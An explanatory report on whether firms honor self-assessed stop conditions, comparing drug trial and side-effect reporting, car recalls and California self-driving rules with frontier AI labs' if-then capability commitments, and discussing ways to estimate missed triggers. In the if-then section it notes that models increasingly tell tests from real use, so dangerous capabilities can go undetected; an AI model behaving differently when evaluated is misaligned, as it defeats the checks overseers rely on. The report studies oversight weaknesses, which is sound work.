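# Do organizations honor stop conditions that they assess themselves?

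## What a self-assessed stop condition is and the steps from evidence to stop

A stop condition is a rule that a firm must halt, restrict or withdraw an activity once a stated condition holds. Drug companies, carmakers and self-driving car companies work under rules of roughly this kind. For example, a company testing a new drug on patients has to end the trial if the drug proves too dangerous, and a carmaker that finds a safety defect has to repair the cars at its own expense. A stop condition is self-assessed when the firm that would bear the cost of stopping also decides whether the condition holds, as is often the case.

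Frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable general AI models, began publishing similar promises in late 2023. They promise that if a model becomes able to do certain dangerous things, the lab will put protections in place before proceeding, or hold the model back. Here too, the lab usually runs the tests and judges the results itself.

A sensible reason to leave the judgment to the firm is that it has the data and the engineers and usually sees trouble first. But the firm also has the most to lose by admitting there is trouble.

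### The four parts

A stop condition has four parts: something to measure, a threshold, a judge and a consequence. Suppose a firm that rents out 1,000 electric scooters in one city promises to take them all off the street if the brakes fail on more than five in a calendar month, and to keep them off until it has fixed the fault. The firm measures how many scooters have brake failures each month, and the threshold is more than five. Its own safety manager is the judge, and the consequence is withdrawing the fleet.

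The trigger is the finding or event that makes the condition apply, in this case a sixth brake failure. A firm trips its condition when it declares that the trigger has occurred, whether on time or late. A sixth brake failure that the firm never declares is a missed trigger.

American law on drug trials contains a real stop condition with the same four parts. *Review of ongoing investigations*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires the sponsor of a trial (the company or person responsible for it) to review the safety evidence as it comes in. A sponsor who determines that the drug presents "an unreasonable and significant risk to subjects" must end the studies that carry the risk within five working days of deciding that they should end. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the drug regulator, will discuss the question if asked. But the regulation sets no numerical threshold for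 the risk, and the deadline starts only when the sponsor decides that the studies should end.

A reporting duty is similar to a stop condition, but it doesn't require the organization to stop. Suppose the city required the scooter firm to report every brake failure within a week. The firm would measure the same thing and might classify it in the same way, but it wouldn't have to take any scooters off the street. Someone at the city might or might not read the reports and act on them.

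### From evidence to stop

After a brake fails, the firm collects evidence, classifies it, decides whether the evidence crosses the threshold, reports, stops and eventually resumes. The stop condition can fail at any of these six steps, and an early failure tends to go unnoticed because the firm never reaches the later steps.

The first step is to collect evidence. In July, riders send the scooter firm 14 complaints about brakes through its app. That number depends partly on the firm. If it had removed the complaint button, or let mechanics replace brake pads without recording it, its July records would have shown few brake problems without anyone lying. American regulators have tried to prevent this for drugs already on sale. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Postmarketing reporting of adverse drug experiences* requires makers to review side-effect information from any source, foreign or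 domestic, including unpublished scientific papers, and to keep the records for ten years.

The mechanics then inspect the 14 scooters. On four, the brakes failed outright. On five, the pads had worn so thin that the scooter stopped late, and on the last five the mechanics find nothing wrong. If only outright failures count, the July total is four and the firm is under its threshold. If worn pads count as well, the total is nine. Whether the firm reaches its threshold therefore depends only on how it classifies worn pads.

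A definition fixed in advance narrows this choice without removing it. Drug makers must send the FDA an urgent report only when a side effect is both "serious" and "unexpected", and the Code of Federal Regulations defines both words. "Unexpected" means absent from the drug's current label, so the death of liver tissue counts as unexpected if the label mentions only raised liver enzymes. California's rule for self-driving test cars left more to the company. *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode*, in the California Code of Regulations, defined a disengagement as a switch out of automated driving after a technical failure or when "the safe operation of the vehicle" required it. Test drivers take over for many reasons, and the company had to decide which of them met that definition. The errors included overreporting. In its *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text*, the California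 Department of Motor Vehicles complained that companies were reporting routine deactivations that had nothing to do with safety.

Suppose the scooter firm does count worn pads and arrives at nine. Someone still has to declare that the stop condition has been met. The mechanics know the figure on July 31, but the safety manager asks for a second inspection, then waits to see whether August looks better, and finally signs on September 15. The declaration comes more than six weeks late, and the full fleet stays on the street in the meantime. The delay can be measured because the threshold was a number. With a threshold such as "unreasonable risk", the firm could argue that it was never late. US car law uses this softer kind of threshold. Under the U.S. Code, a carmaker must notify the regulator and owners when it learns of a defect and "decides in good faith" that the defect is related to safety.

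Reporting deadlines start at different points. For drugs on sale, the maker has 15 calendar days from the day it receives the information. For drugs in trials, the Code of Federal Regulations also allows 15 days, but they run from the day the sponsor determines that the information qualifies. *Defect and Noncompliance Responsibility and Reports* (2020), also in the Code, gives carmakers five working days after they or the regulator determine that a defect is safety related. An inspector can check when a firm received information, but a determination depends on when the firm makes up its mind, so a firm can put off the decision and still appear to report on time. Carmakers must at least give the regulator a dated chronology of the events behind their decision, which the regulator can check the decision against.

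The next step is the stop itself. The scooter firm promised to withdraw its whole fleet, but in September it withdraws only the 300 oldest scooters and lowers the top speed of the other 700. This may be good engineering, but it isn't what the firm promised, and nobody else had a say in whether it was enough. Some rules provide for a partial stop from the start. Once a carmaker has notified its dealers of a defect, the U.S. Code's *Title 49—Transportation* bars them from selling or leasing the affected new cars until the cars are repaired, and it puts similar limits on rental companies. Privately owned cars stay on the road until their owners bring them in.

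In October the firm fits new pads and puts all 1,000 scooters back. It had promised to keep them off the street until it fixed the fault, and the safety manager who signed late in September now decides that the fault is gone. The firm could also resume by rewriting the promise. If it raises the threshold from five failures to fifteen, a month like July would no longer trigger a stop. California has recently given the decision to resume to the regulator for one kind of case. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) explains that self-driving companies under a DMV restriction can ask the department to lift it by submitting data on how they addressed the problem.

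### If-then commitments

The labs' version of a stop condition is the if-then commitment. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, described it in a 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment. In general, the commitment is that if an AI model has capability X, protections Y must be in place, and the developer will delay releasing or even developing the model if it needs more time to add them.

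Karnofsky's main example is chemical and biological weapons. Few people have the expertise to make one, and fewer still would want to. A model that could coach a novice through the work, as a human expert might, would remove much of that protection. Karnofsky therefore places the capability threshold, which he calls a tripwire, at the point where a model's advice gives a malicious person a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. He suggests that "substantial" could mean more than 10 percent. The person he has in mind probably has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no deep expertise in the field.

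The "then" half of the example lists safeguards, which are measures against misuse, theft or unauthorized action of a model. The developer may release the model only in a form that reliably prevents even determined users from extracting such advice. It must also store the model so securely that terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who has them can undo the training that makes the model refuse dangerous requests. A developer that cannot do both should neither release such a model nor keep a copy. Karnofsky expects that in practice this means pausing development when warning signs appear.

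To find out whether a model is near the threshold, a lab runs capability tests, which are sets of tasks designed to show how much dangerous help the model can give. In the ideal test, novices would try to build and release a real weapon, some with the model's help and some without, and the lab would compare how many succeeded. Nobody can run that test, but a lab can approximate it with laboratory work on a harmless organism that poses similar difficulties. Such studies are slow and expensive, and the most common tests in 2024 were much simpler, such as questions on chemistry and biology. These simpler tests are easier than the real task by design, so a model that does badly on them would probably be a poor substitute for an expert, but one that does well might be dangerous or might have memorized similar questions from its training data.

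So the easier tests can show that a model lacks a dangerous capability but cannot show that it has one, and as models improve, these tests stop ruling the capability out. Karnofsky proposes a buffer, in which the lab acts when tests suggest that the capability is close, without waiting for proof that it is present. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes something similar: several companies released models in 2025 with additional safeguards because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

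The evidence can also make a model look safer than it is. A model that seems to lack a capability may show it when given a different prompt, more training or better tools, so the result depends on how hard the testers try. Bengio and colleagues add that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so testers could miss dangerous capabilities before release.

Unlike the scooter promise, an if-then commitment forces a stop only when the safeguards are not ready. When a model reaches the threshold, the lab can switch on safeguards it prepared months earlier, release the model on schedule and still keep its word. Counting pauses is therefore a poor way to measure whether labs honor these commitments. Because a stop also depends on the safeguards, the lab makes two judgments, one about the model's capability and one about whether the safeguards are good enough. For the second, Karnofsky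 suggests a dedicated team, perhaps from outside the company, that tries to break the safeguards and approves them only if it can't.

Karnofsky did not expect self-assessment to be enough. He argued that, in the long run, voluntary commitments will not keep companies from racing toward large commercial opportunities, and that the scheme needs outside auditors and regulation. He also accepted that early commitments might contain an escape clause that lets a lab stop complying if a rival that has made no such promise is close to building a more capable model. The lab would then also have to judge how far along its rivals are. His doubts about voluntary commitments deserve some weight because he had spent the previous months encouraging companies to adopt them.

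### Four regimes side by side

The records of drug makers, carmakers and self-driving car companies are only partly useful for judging AI labs, because many of the rules in those industries require companies to report information, and only some end a company's permission to do something. The table has two rows for drugs because the law treats trials and sales differently. The row on self-driving tests describes California's disengagement rule, which the state's April 2026 regulations replace.

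| Regime | Trigger | Who judges | What follows | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug side effects, in trials | Unreasonable and significant risk to participants | The sponsor | The sponsor ends the studies that carry the risk | Binding federal rule |
| Drug side effects, on sale | A serious side effect that is not on the label | The maker | A report to the FDA within 15 days; sales continue | Binding; the FDA may withdraw approval if the maker fails to report |
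| Car defects | A defect related to safety | The maker, though the regulator can also decide | A report, free repairs, and no sale of unrepaired new cars | Binding statute and federal rules |
| Self-driving tests (California) | A disengagement | The company | A yearly report; testing continues | Binding, but only as a duty to report |
| AI labs | A model at or near a capability threshold | The lab | Safeguards, or a pause if they are not ready | Mostly voluntary |

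The drug trial rule is fully a stop condition, but the car rules are only partly one. A carmaker's own finding bars it from selling new stock and commits it to paying for repairs, but most of the affected cars stay in use. The Secretary of Transportation can also make the finding and order the recall, so the maker is not the only judge.

The rule for drugs on sale requires makers to report harm. Filing a report does not interrupt sales, and under the Code of Federal Regulations, a maker need not admit that the drug caused the harm. The rule's penalty, loss of approval, is for failing to keep records and make reports.

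California's disengagement reports were also a reporting duty. They covered only testing, not commercial service, and the California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026) describes them as not designed for comparing companies. According to the California State Assembly paper, the DMV took permits away from Pony.AI and Cruise after crashes. The new regulations do contain a different kind of self-assessed condition. Under the California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, a company may not test on public roads unless it "has reasonably determined that it is safe" to do so. This condition governs starting, and it is less clear how far it would oblige a company to stop if it later decided that testing was unsafe.

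The AI labs' commitments are worded like stop conditions but have the least legal backing. In 2025, twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks, which contain these commitments. Bengio and colleagues found that most efforts to manage AI risk remained voluntary, although a few jurisdictions had begun to require some practices by law.

The reporting duties therefore provide only indirect evidence about the labs. They can show whether firms recognize bad news and pass it on when the law requires it and a single report does them little harm. If firms are often late even then, it would be surprising if labs declared a trigger faster when doing so is voluntary and might delay a product. Prompt reporting would be much weaker evidence about the labs, since a firm can file every report on time without ever having faced a decision to stop.

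## How to measure compliance when missed triggers stay hidden

The natural measure of whether firms honor their stop conditions is the share of triggers they declare and how soon they declare them. Calculating this requires a complete list of the triggers that occurred, which nobody has. Declarations go on record, but undeclared triggers usually come to light only through a lawsuit, a leak or an accident, and many presumably never do.

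### What the public record leaves out

Suppose 100 triggers occur in an industry. Firms declare 60 of them on time and 20 late, and never declare the other 20. An outsider sees only the 80 declarations and concludes that firms declared 75 percent of triggers on time, when the true figure is 60 percent.

Comparisons between industries can rank the less compliant one higher. Suppose a second industry also has 100 triggers, and its firms declare 60 on time and never declare the other 40. Its public record contains no late declarations, so it looks better than the first industry, where firms eventually declared 20 more. A regulator that fines firms for late declarations but cannot detect undeclared triggers could lead firms in the first industry to stay silent instead of declaring late.

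More declarations can also be a good sign. At the end of 2007, Ohio introduced a mandatory online system for wastewater plants to report their discharges. The system checked each report and emailed the plant within 24 hours if a figure was over its limit. *Evidence of How Electronic Reporting and Automated Auditing Affects Regulatory Compliance* (Gray, Shadbegian and Wolverton, 2026) compares Ohio's plants with those in Indiana, which had no such requirement. Relative to Indiana, complete reporting rose by about 7 percentage points and reported violations by about 1 point, yet discharges of suspended solids fell. Anyone counting only violations would have thought that the system had made compliance worse. Better reporting may not explain the whole increase in reported violations, since Ohio's inspectors also seem to have become better at choosing which plants to visit.

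The missed triggers that become public are not representative of those that stay hidden. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009) studied the reported frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. They found that detection relied heavily on employees, journalists and industry regulators, and less than one might expect on investors or auditors. Reputation seemed to motivate journalists mainly in large cases. A missed trigger is therefore more likely to become public if an employee speaks up or the case is large. A sample of famous scandals will also consist almost entirely of firms that behaved badly, because a trigger that a firm handles well rarely becomes a scandal.

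In *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023), the same economists later estimated how much fraud stays hidden. After the Enron scandal broke in 2001, Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, collapsed. Its other clients, about a fifth of large listed US companies, came under intense scrutiny from new auditors, journalists and investors. The economists counted frauds that had begun before the collapse and assumed that they were equally common among Andersen's clients and other companies. If so, the higher discovery rate among Andersen's clients shows how much ordinary scrutiny misses. Their best estimate is that only a third of frauds come to light in normal times, and even that is probably too high, because intense scrutiny also misses some frauds. For cartels, *A Tip of the Iceberg?* (2013) estimates that authorities discover less than a fifth of participating firms.

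Neither fraction applies directly to stop conditions. People who commit fraud or fix prices generally know it and hide it, whereas a firm can fail to notice that it has met its own trigger because it ran a poor test. But both fractions are evidence that more cases can stay hidden than are found.

### Recovering the total from a second list

Researchers can estimate the total number of triggers by comparing the firms' own list with a second list compiled without their help. Biologists developed this method, called capture-recapture, to count fish. In the first invented industry, the firms' list has 80 triggers. Suppose an insurer's claim files contain 50 triggers, and 40 of those also appear on the firms' list. The firms then declared 80 percent of the insurer's triggers. If they declared the same share of all triggers, their 80 declarations are 80 percent of the total, which is 100. The general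 formula multiplies the lengths of the two lists and divides by the overlap: 80 × 50 / 40 = 100.

Norwegian records of deaths at work show how well the formula works on real data. Employers there must report such deaths to the Labour Inspection Authority, and doctors can separately mark a death as an occupational accident on the death certificate. Gjertsen, Lund and Wergeland (2022), in *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country*, found 171 deaths on the authority's list for 2000 to 2003, 141 in the mortality register and 98 in both. The formula gives 171 × 141 / 98 = 246. The researchers merged these two lists with two registers of compensation claims and counted 246 different deaths.

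The exact match was partly luck. Pairing the authority's list with the public compensation register instead gave an estimate of 265, and any death missing from all four registers would push the true total above 246. Still, both estimates are much closer to the true total than the authority's own count of 171. Marcum, Chin and colleagues (2017) note in *Self-Reported Work-Related Injury or Illness* that studies in the United States have found that a national survey of employers misses between 20 and 70 percent of cases when compared with workers' compensation records.

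The method assumes that the two lists are independent, so a trigger the firm declared is as likely to appear on the second list as one it hid. If the insurer learns of most triggers from the firms' own announcements, the overlap might be 48 instead of 40. The estimate then drops to about 83, and only 3 triggers appear to be hidden instead of 20. If the second list comes from whistleblowers, who have little reason to report what a firm has already admitted, the overlap might be only 32, and the estimate rises to 125.

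Estimates are probably more often too low than too high. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases*, a review of studies that used hospital records, warns that the doctors who enter a diagnosis are often the same people who notify the other registers. Serious cases can also be easier for everyone to notice. Kreshpaj, Bodin and colleagues (2021), in *Under-reporting of non-fatal occupational injuries*, compared injuries that Swedish employers reported with claims that workers made to an insurer. They estimated that 18.1 percent of injuries that led to no hospital or specialist care were missing from both lists, but only 3.4 percent of those that put the worker in hospital. Estimating each level of severity separately, as they did, removes some of the problem. Checking whether two lists are independent requires a third, so the French review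 recommends at least three.

A list can also lose its independence. China moved its air pollution monitoring stations from local governments to outside firms that the central government selected. *Strategic Capture of Monitors* (Fisman, Wang and Ye, 2026) found that local governments then began buying more from the firms that monitored them. After such purchases, according to the paper's slides, reported fine-particle pollution fell by 6 percent while satellite measurements did not change.

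There is almost no usable second list for AI labs. Public databases of AI incidents are one candidate, but they record harm, and a model can reach a capability threshold without harming anyone. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) matched 1,901 incidents from these databases to the securities filings of the companies involved and found that the companies had reported fewer than 2 percent of them. But securities law requires companies to disclose only what would matter to investors, so most of these omissions probably broke no rule.

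A better second list would come from outsiders who test the same models for the same capabilities. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) notes that labs often rely on internal, proprietary tests, so others can't easily verify whether a model has crossed a threshold. Small numbers would also make the estimate unstable. If labs had declared four triggers and outside testers had found three, the estimated total would be 6 if two triggers appeared on both lists, but 12 if only one did.

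### What a single "not reached" is worth

A board member or journalist often has only one announcement to judge, in which a lab says its model has not reached the threshold. For example, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes OpenAI's Preparedness Framework as stating that the company had no models with "Critical levels of capability", the highest level in its scheme. How much such a statement should reassure them depends on how likely the model was to reach the threshold, and how likely the lab would have been to admit it if it had.

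Call the first probability q and the second r, and assume for now that the firm never declares a threshold that its model has not met. Suppose q is 0.3, so that in 100 situations 30 models have met the threshold and 70 have not. If r is 0.8, the firms declare 24 of the 30 and announce "not reached" for the other 6. They also announce "not reached" for the 70 models that have not met it, so 6 of the 76 announcements are wrong, or about 8 percent. If r is only 0.4, 18 of 88 are wrong, or about 20 percent. In general, the probability that a model has met the threshold when the firm announces "not reached" is q(1 − r) / (1 − qr).

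| Probability before the announcement (q) | After "not reached", if r = 0.8 | After "not reached", if r = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1% | 3% |
| 30% | 8% | 20% |
| 70% | 32% | 58% |

A firm's statement that it has met no trigger becomes less reassuring as q rises, and q should rise as models improve. A low r can reflect poor testing rather than dishonesty, since a firm that tests badly will miss thresholds it would willingly have declared. r also depends on when it is measured. In the invented industry, firms eventually declare 80 percent of triggers but only 60 percent on time. Just after the deadline, r is therefore 0.6, and a firm's report of no trigger lowers the probability that one was met only from 30 percent to about 15 percent.

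The assumption of no false declarations doesn't fit AI labs very well. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that some labs make an announcement when a model merely sets off an early warning or when they can't rule a threshold out. A lab that declares whenever it is unsure will sometimes declare a threshold its model has not met, but it should also miss fewer real ones. Suppose such a lab declares 95 percent of met thresholds and half of unmet ones. If q is 0.3, "not reached" is then wrong only about 4 percent of the time. A flat denial is therefore more reliable from a lab that is willing to say "we can't rule it out" than from one that never does.

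### Signs of avoidance

Sometimes a firm's results suggest that it is avoiding its threshold. If the limit is 100 and an unusual number of results fall between 90 and 100, with very few just above, a pattern economists call bunching, someone may be adjusting the figures.

In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants had to hire and pay auditors to measure their pollution. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) compares the auditors' readings of airborne particles with unannounced measurements that an independent agency made at the same plants. The auditors reported 73 percent of plants at 75 to 100 percent of the legal limit and 7 percent above it. The agency found 19 percent of plants in that range and 59 percent above the limit.

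Without the second set of measurements, the bunching would have had two innocent explanations. Plants might have cleaned up just enough to comply, since going further costs money, or the regulator might have set the limit where most plants could narrowly meet it. In either case the agency's readings would also have clustered below the limit, and they didn't. An AI lab could likewise train a model to stay safely under a limit, which might be what the limit was for. Bunching is therefore a reason to measure again, but establishing it takes many results, not a few scores near a limit, such as xAI's.

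A firm can also avoid a bad result by not taking the measurement. Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021), in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, tested whether US local governments skipped air pollution readings on days when they had issued pollution alerts based on their own forecasts. One monitor in Jersey City took 33 percent fewer samples on alert days. The study covered more than 1,300 monitors and found clusters with a similar pattern in 14 metropolitan areas. If the monitoring schedule is fixed, polluters can adapt to it. Some American monitors run only every sixth day, and Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite data to show that the air was significantly worse on the days in between. A lab could similarly skip the hardest test for its strongest model, or test an early version and release a later one.

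### Careful delay and reluctant delay

Late declarations are visible, unlike missed triggers, but hard to interpret. A firm that takes six weeks to declare a trigger may have been checking that it had been met or putting off an expensive decision, and it will say it was checking in either case.

One difference is whether the firm checks good results as carefully as bad ones, meaning those that show a threshold has been met. Suppose a test detects a met threshold 80 percent of the time, and errors on repeated tests are unrelated. A firm that repeats the test only after a bad result, and declares only if the second result is also bad, will catch just 64 percent of met thresholds. If it always ran the test three times and went with the majority, it would catch about 90 percent. A firm that rechecks only bad results may sincerely want to avoid false alarms, and it will have fewer of them, but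 it will also miss more real triggers, even if nobody falsifies a result.

Dates can help to tell the two kinds of delay apart. The scooter firm's count was complete on July 31, but its safety manager didn't sign for it until September 15. If the second inspection took six days and nothing else happened in the other forty, checking doesn't explain most of the delay. An investigator would want to know when each piece of evidence arrived, who saw it, and when the firm ordered each further test and got the result. The investigator would also ask whether the firm took precautions while the mechanics looked again, such as limiting the scooters' speed, which would be a sign of care.

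An investigator with many cases could use the approach that Mu and colleagues used for monitors and test whether delays vary with something that should not affect honest checking. Difficult evidence should take longer to assess whether or not a product launch is near. If delays on equally difficult evidence grow as a launch or an earnings report approaches, reluctance is the more likely explanation. It is also the more likely explanation if declarations tend to follow a journalist's call or a regulator's letter rather than a new test result. Carmakers' recall chronologies contain some of the necessary dates, but the investigator also needs the cases in which a firm investigated and decided that there was no trigger, to see whether it closed those faster.

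## How drug makers report side effects and withdraw products

Outsiders can check whether drug makers meet the 15-day deadline for reporting serious and unexpected side effects, because each adverse event report in the FDA's database includes the date the company received the information. These reports record harm to patients who took a drug, whether or not the drug caused it.

Filing a side effect report doesn't interrupt a drug's sales, but the FDA searches these reports for safety signals. A safety signal is evidence, from many reports or a study, that a drug may cause a harm not yet recognized. It can lead to a warning, a restriction or the end of sales. When reports arrive late or not at all, these steps are less likely to happen in time.

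### What the company decides for itself

The company can't change the 15-day reporting deadline, but it decides whether the deadline applies to an event. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, an event is serious if it is life-threatening or results in death, a hospital stay, lasting disability or a birth defect. Other events count if the company decides, using "appropriate medical judgment", that the patient may need treatment to prevent one of those outcomes. One of the regulation's examples is convulsions that don't put the patient in hospital.

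The company also compares the event with the drug's label to decide whether it is unexpected. If the label lists strokes in general, a stroke from a clot in the brain is still unexpected, because it is more specific than the label.

If a company classifies an event as not serious, or as expected, it still reports the event to the FDA, but in a periodic report. It files these reports quarterly for the first three years after the drug's approval and annually after that. A company that wrongly downgrades an event can therefore report it a year late without appearing to miss a deadline.

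The company has more discretion over events in studies of a drug already on sale. It must send the FDA a 15-day report only if it "concludes that there is a reasonable possibility" that the drug caused the harm. But it must forward reports from patients and doctors even if it thinks the drug did not cause the harm.

The company also decides whether a report is valid. The FDA's *Postmarketing Adverse Event Reporting Compliance Program* lists four required elements: an identifiable patient, an identifiable reporter, a suspect drug, and an adverse event or death. If call-center staff fail to record anything that identifies the patient, the company can set the case aside as invalid.

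### How often the reports are late

Paul Ma, Iván Marinovic and Pinar Karaca-Mandic published the main study of the 15-day rule in 2015. They compared when the company and the FDA each received the information in 1,613,079 reports that drug makers sent to the FDA under the rule between January 2004 and June 2014. According to Healio's *Reporting of serious AEs to FDA often delayed by drug companies* (2015), 160,383 of the reports (9.94 percent) were late.

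Slightly more than half of the late reports arrived between 16 and 90 days after the company had the information. Of all reports, 2.19 percent took 91 to 180 days and 2.47 percent took longer. About 75,000 reports took more than three months, and nearly 40,000 of those took more than six.

Companies sent 88.25 percent of reports involving a death on time, compared with 90.71 percent of other reports, and 40,464 of the late reports involved a death. The gap is small, but one would expect companies to report deaths faster, and the gap widens with longer delays. *Are Big Drug Companies Too Slow to Report Patient Deaths* (Andrews, 2015) reports that companies took between 16 and 90 days to send 6.4 percent of reports involving a death and 5.2 percent of the others. They took more than 90 days to send almost 6 percent and 4 percent, respectively.

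Ma and his colleagues suggest an innocent explanation for late reports, that companies may spend extra time verifying a death. But they add that the regulation doesn't let companies delay a report for this reason, according to MDedge's *Drug manufacturers delayed reporting serious unexpected adverse events*. A company is supposed to send what it has within 15 days, investigate, and send a follow-up within 15 days of learning more. China's rule separates reporting from investigation even more sharply. Its regulator wants preliminary notice within 24 hours of any death that a drug on sale might have caused, and the full report within 15 days, according to *Global pharmacovigilance reporting* (2026). Verification could explain why a report arrives in the fourth week, but it is a poor explanation for one that arrives after six months.

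Differences between companies could also produce the gap. A firm that sells cancer drugs will receive many reports of deaths, and if its whole reporting system is slow, its death reports will be late even if nobody singled them out. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for the patient's age, sex and weight, for other prescriptions, for who had reported the event, and for whether the report was electronic or on paper. But none of those adjustments would remove differences in speed between companies. The figures therefore show that companies didn't give deaths priority, but not that they deliberately held back the reports.

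Rita Redberg, who edited the journal that published the study, wrote that companies had faced no disciplinary action for missing the deadline. Marinovic told Andrews that either the regulations were unreasonable or enforcement was weak.

A newer study covers medical devices, whose makers have 30 days to report an adverse event. *Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers* (Everhart, Karaca-Mandic and colleagues, 2025) examined about 4.4 million reports from September 2019 to December 2022. According to MedTech Dive, 71 percent were on time, 4.5 percent took 31 to 180 days, 9.1 percent took longer, and 15.5 percent had missing or invalid dates.

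The rate of late reporting by device makers depends on how one treats reports with missing dates. BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns* says that more than 1.2 million reports missed the deadline, but reports with a known delay total only about 600,000, so the larger figure appears to include those without a usable date. Without those, about 84 percent of reports were on time, which is somewhat worse than for drugs even though device makers have twice as long to report.

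Three manufacturers and 13 devices accounted for more than half of the late reports. An industry average can therefore be a poor guide to any particular firm, which may almost always report on time or be one of the few responsible for most late reports.

### The reports that companies never sent

The 90 percent figure covers only reports that reached the FDA. Reports that companies never sent are missing from the record, just as undeclared triggers are, so the true share sent on time is probably lower.

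Ma and his colleagues thought their figures understated the problem for this reason and two others. Companies can avoid the deadline by classifying an event as not serious, and because they supply the receipt date themselves, they can make a late report look on time by entering a later date. According to Andrews, the FDA had sent warning letters about both practices.

Patients and doctors can also report side effects directly to the FDA, which in principle gives researchers a second list to compare with the companies' own. But only about 30,000 of the roughly 640,000 reports the FDA received in 2013 came to it directly. People who write to the FDA presumably seldom write to the manufacturer as well, so the overlap between the lists would be small and hard to interpret. *Early Evaluation of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) Adverse Event Monitoring* (Lakhan, 2026) describes a dashboard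 the FDA opened in March 2026 that shows incoming reports in close to real time. The dashboard lets outsiders see submitted reports sooner, but it doesn't show reports that companies don't submit.

Most of what outsiders know about unsent reports comes from inspections. In 2012, during a routine inspection by British inspectors under a European program, the Swiss drug maker Roche identified about 80,000 reports that nobody had evaluated to decide whether European regulators should receive them. They included 15,161 reports of deaths. In *European Medicines Agency acts on deficiencies in Roche medicines-safety reporting* (2012), the agency traces the reports to a program Roche sponsored in the United States to help patients with insurance and payment. Staff recorded every death among participants, whatever the cause, partly because they had to stop shipping medicine to those patients.

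The reports weren't in Roche's global safety database (Wise, 2012, *European drug agency criticises Roche for failing to report adverse reactions*). Roche therefore had the information but hadn't treated it as safety evidence. Inspectors also found problems with how the company evaluated and reported about 23,000 other suspected side effects and about 600 from clinical trials.

The figure of 80,000 overstates the number of missed triggers. Many of the patients had serious diseases and may have died of them, some doctors may have reported the same cases separately, and Roche later gave a smaller total. Still, 80,000 is half the roughly 160,000 late reports that Ma and his colleagues counted for all drug makers over more than ten years, and it comes from a single company's file that no study of late reports would have picked up.

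Regulators then reviewed the new data, found no important new safety concerns, and left their advice on Roche's medicines unchanged, according to the EMA's *European Medicines Agency finalises review of medicines concerned by Roche pharmacovigilance inspection*. That makes concealment a less likely explanation than carelessness, since the reports contained little worth hiding. But Roche could not have known that without evaluating them. The European authorities opened infringement proceedings in October 2012. According to the EMA's *European Commission closes infringement procedure against Roche*, the company accepted all the findings, and the Commission eventually closed the case because it was satisfied with how Roche had fixed the problems.

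FDA investigators inspected the US arm of Novo Nordisk, which makes Ozempic, in January and February 2025. The FDA's resulting warning letter, *Novo Nordisk Inc* (2026), describes several failures that show how reportable cases can go missing.

One problem was in Novo's written procedure, which let staff reject a case if the person reporting it believed that the drug wasn't responsible. A patient taking liraglutide, another of the company's drugs, had a disabling stroke and said that it was unrelated to the drug, so Novo rejected the case. American rules require the report whatever anyone believes about the cause. The company's own analysis had noted that the exclusion was consistent with foreign rules, so it seems more likely that the company wrote the procedure for other countries than that it was trying to hide strokes.

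Novo discovered in April 2024 that staff and contractors were rejecting reportable cases, and it identified the procedure as a cause. It closed its internal investigation that December without removing the faulty definition from the current procedure or confirming that all the missing reports had gone to the FDA. The company later said it had sent them by February 6, 2025, the day before the inspection ended.

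Novo mishandled other cases at different stages. It declared a report of a man's death invalid because, it said, nothing identified the patient, but the inspectors found the identifier in the company's own source documents. Another patient reported suicidal thoughts on December 9, 2024, and Novo did not medically review the case until February 3, after the inspectors had noticed it. Novo sent the case to the FDA two days later, 58 days after receiving it. A physician told a company representative about a patient's suicide, and Novo still had not submitted that case when the FDA issued its letter in March 2026.

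In a study like Ma's, the report of suicidal thoughts would count as one late report. The stroke and the suicide would not appear until somebody reported them. The inspection doesn't reveal how common such cases are, because inspectors look for failures and the letter gives examples. CBS News' *FDA warns Novo Nordisk over unreported potential Ozempic side effects* points out that the FDA did not say whether the drugs had caused the harm. Bloomberg Law's *Novo Warned on Lax Reporting of Ozempic Side Effects, Deaths* (2026) quotes the company as saying it would address the concerns "expeditiously and holistically". The FDA thought the company's plans were not detailed enough to tell whether they would work.

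British inspection statistics suggest that Novo and Roche are not isolated cases. In 2021–22 the MHRA, the UK medicines regulator, inspected 32 companies and recorded six critical findings, 72 major ones and 91 minor ones. A finding can cover anything from a missing document to a serious failure, so these numbers don't show how often companies failed to send reports. But they make it unlikely that the average drug maker's system works as its written procedures require.

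### From reports to a signal: Vioxx

A company can forward every report on time and still fail to recognize what the reports show together. The 15-day rule sets a deadline for reporting a single case, but no threshold for how many cases, or how large a difference between two groups of patients, should count as a finding. The MHRA's *GPvP Inspection Metrics* for 2016–17 describes a critical finding against a company that repeatedly left some of the safety reports in its own database out of its search for signals, even after an earlier inspection had raised the problem.

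The painkiller rofecoxib, which Merck sold as Vioxx, is the best-documented case of a disputed signal, because lawsuits later revealed the company's internal analyses. The FDA approved it in May 1999. It was meant to relieve arthritis with less stomach damage than older painkillers. In VIGOR, a trial of 8,076 patients, it roughly halved serious stomach and gut injuries compared with naproxen, an older painkiller, but the patients on Vioxx also had more heart attacks.

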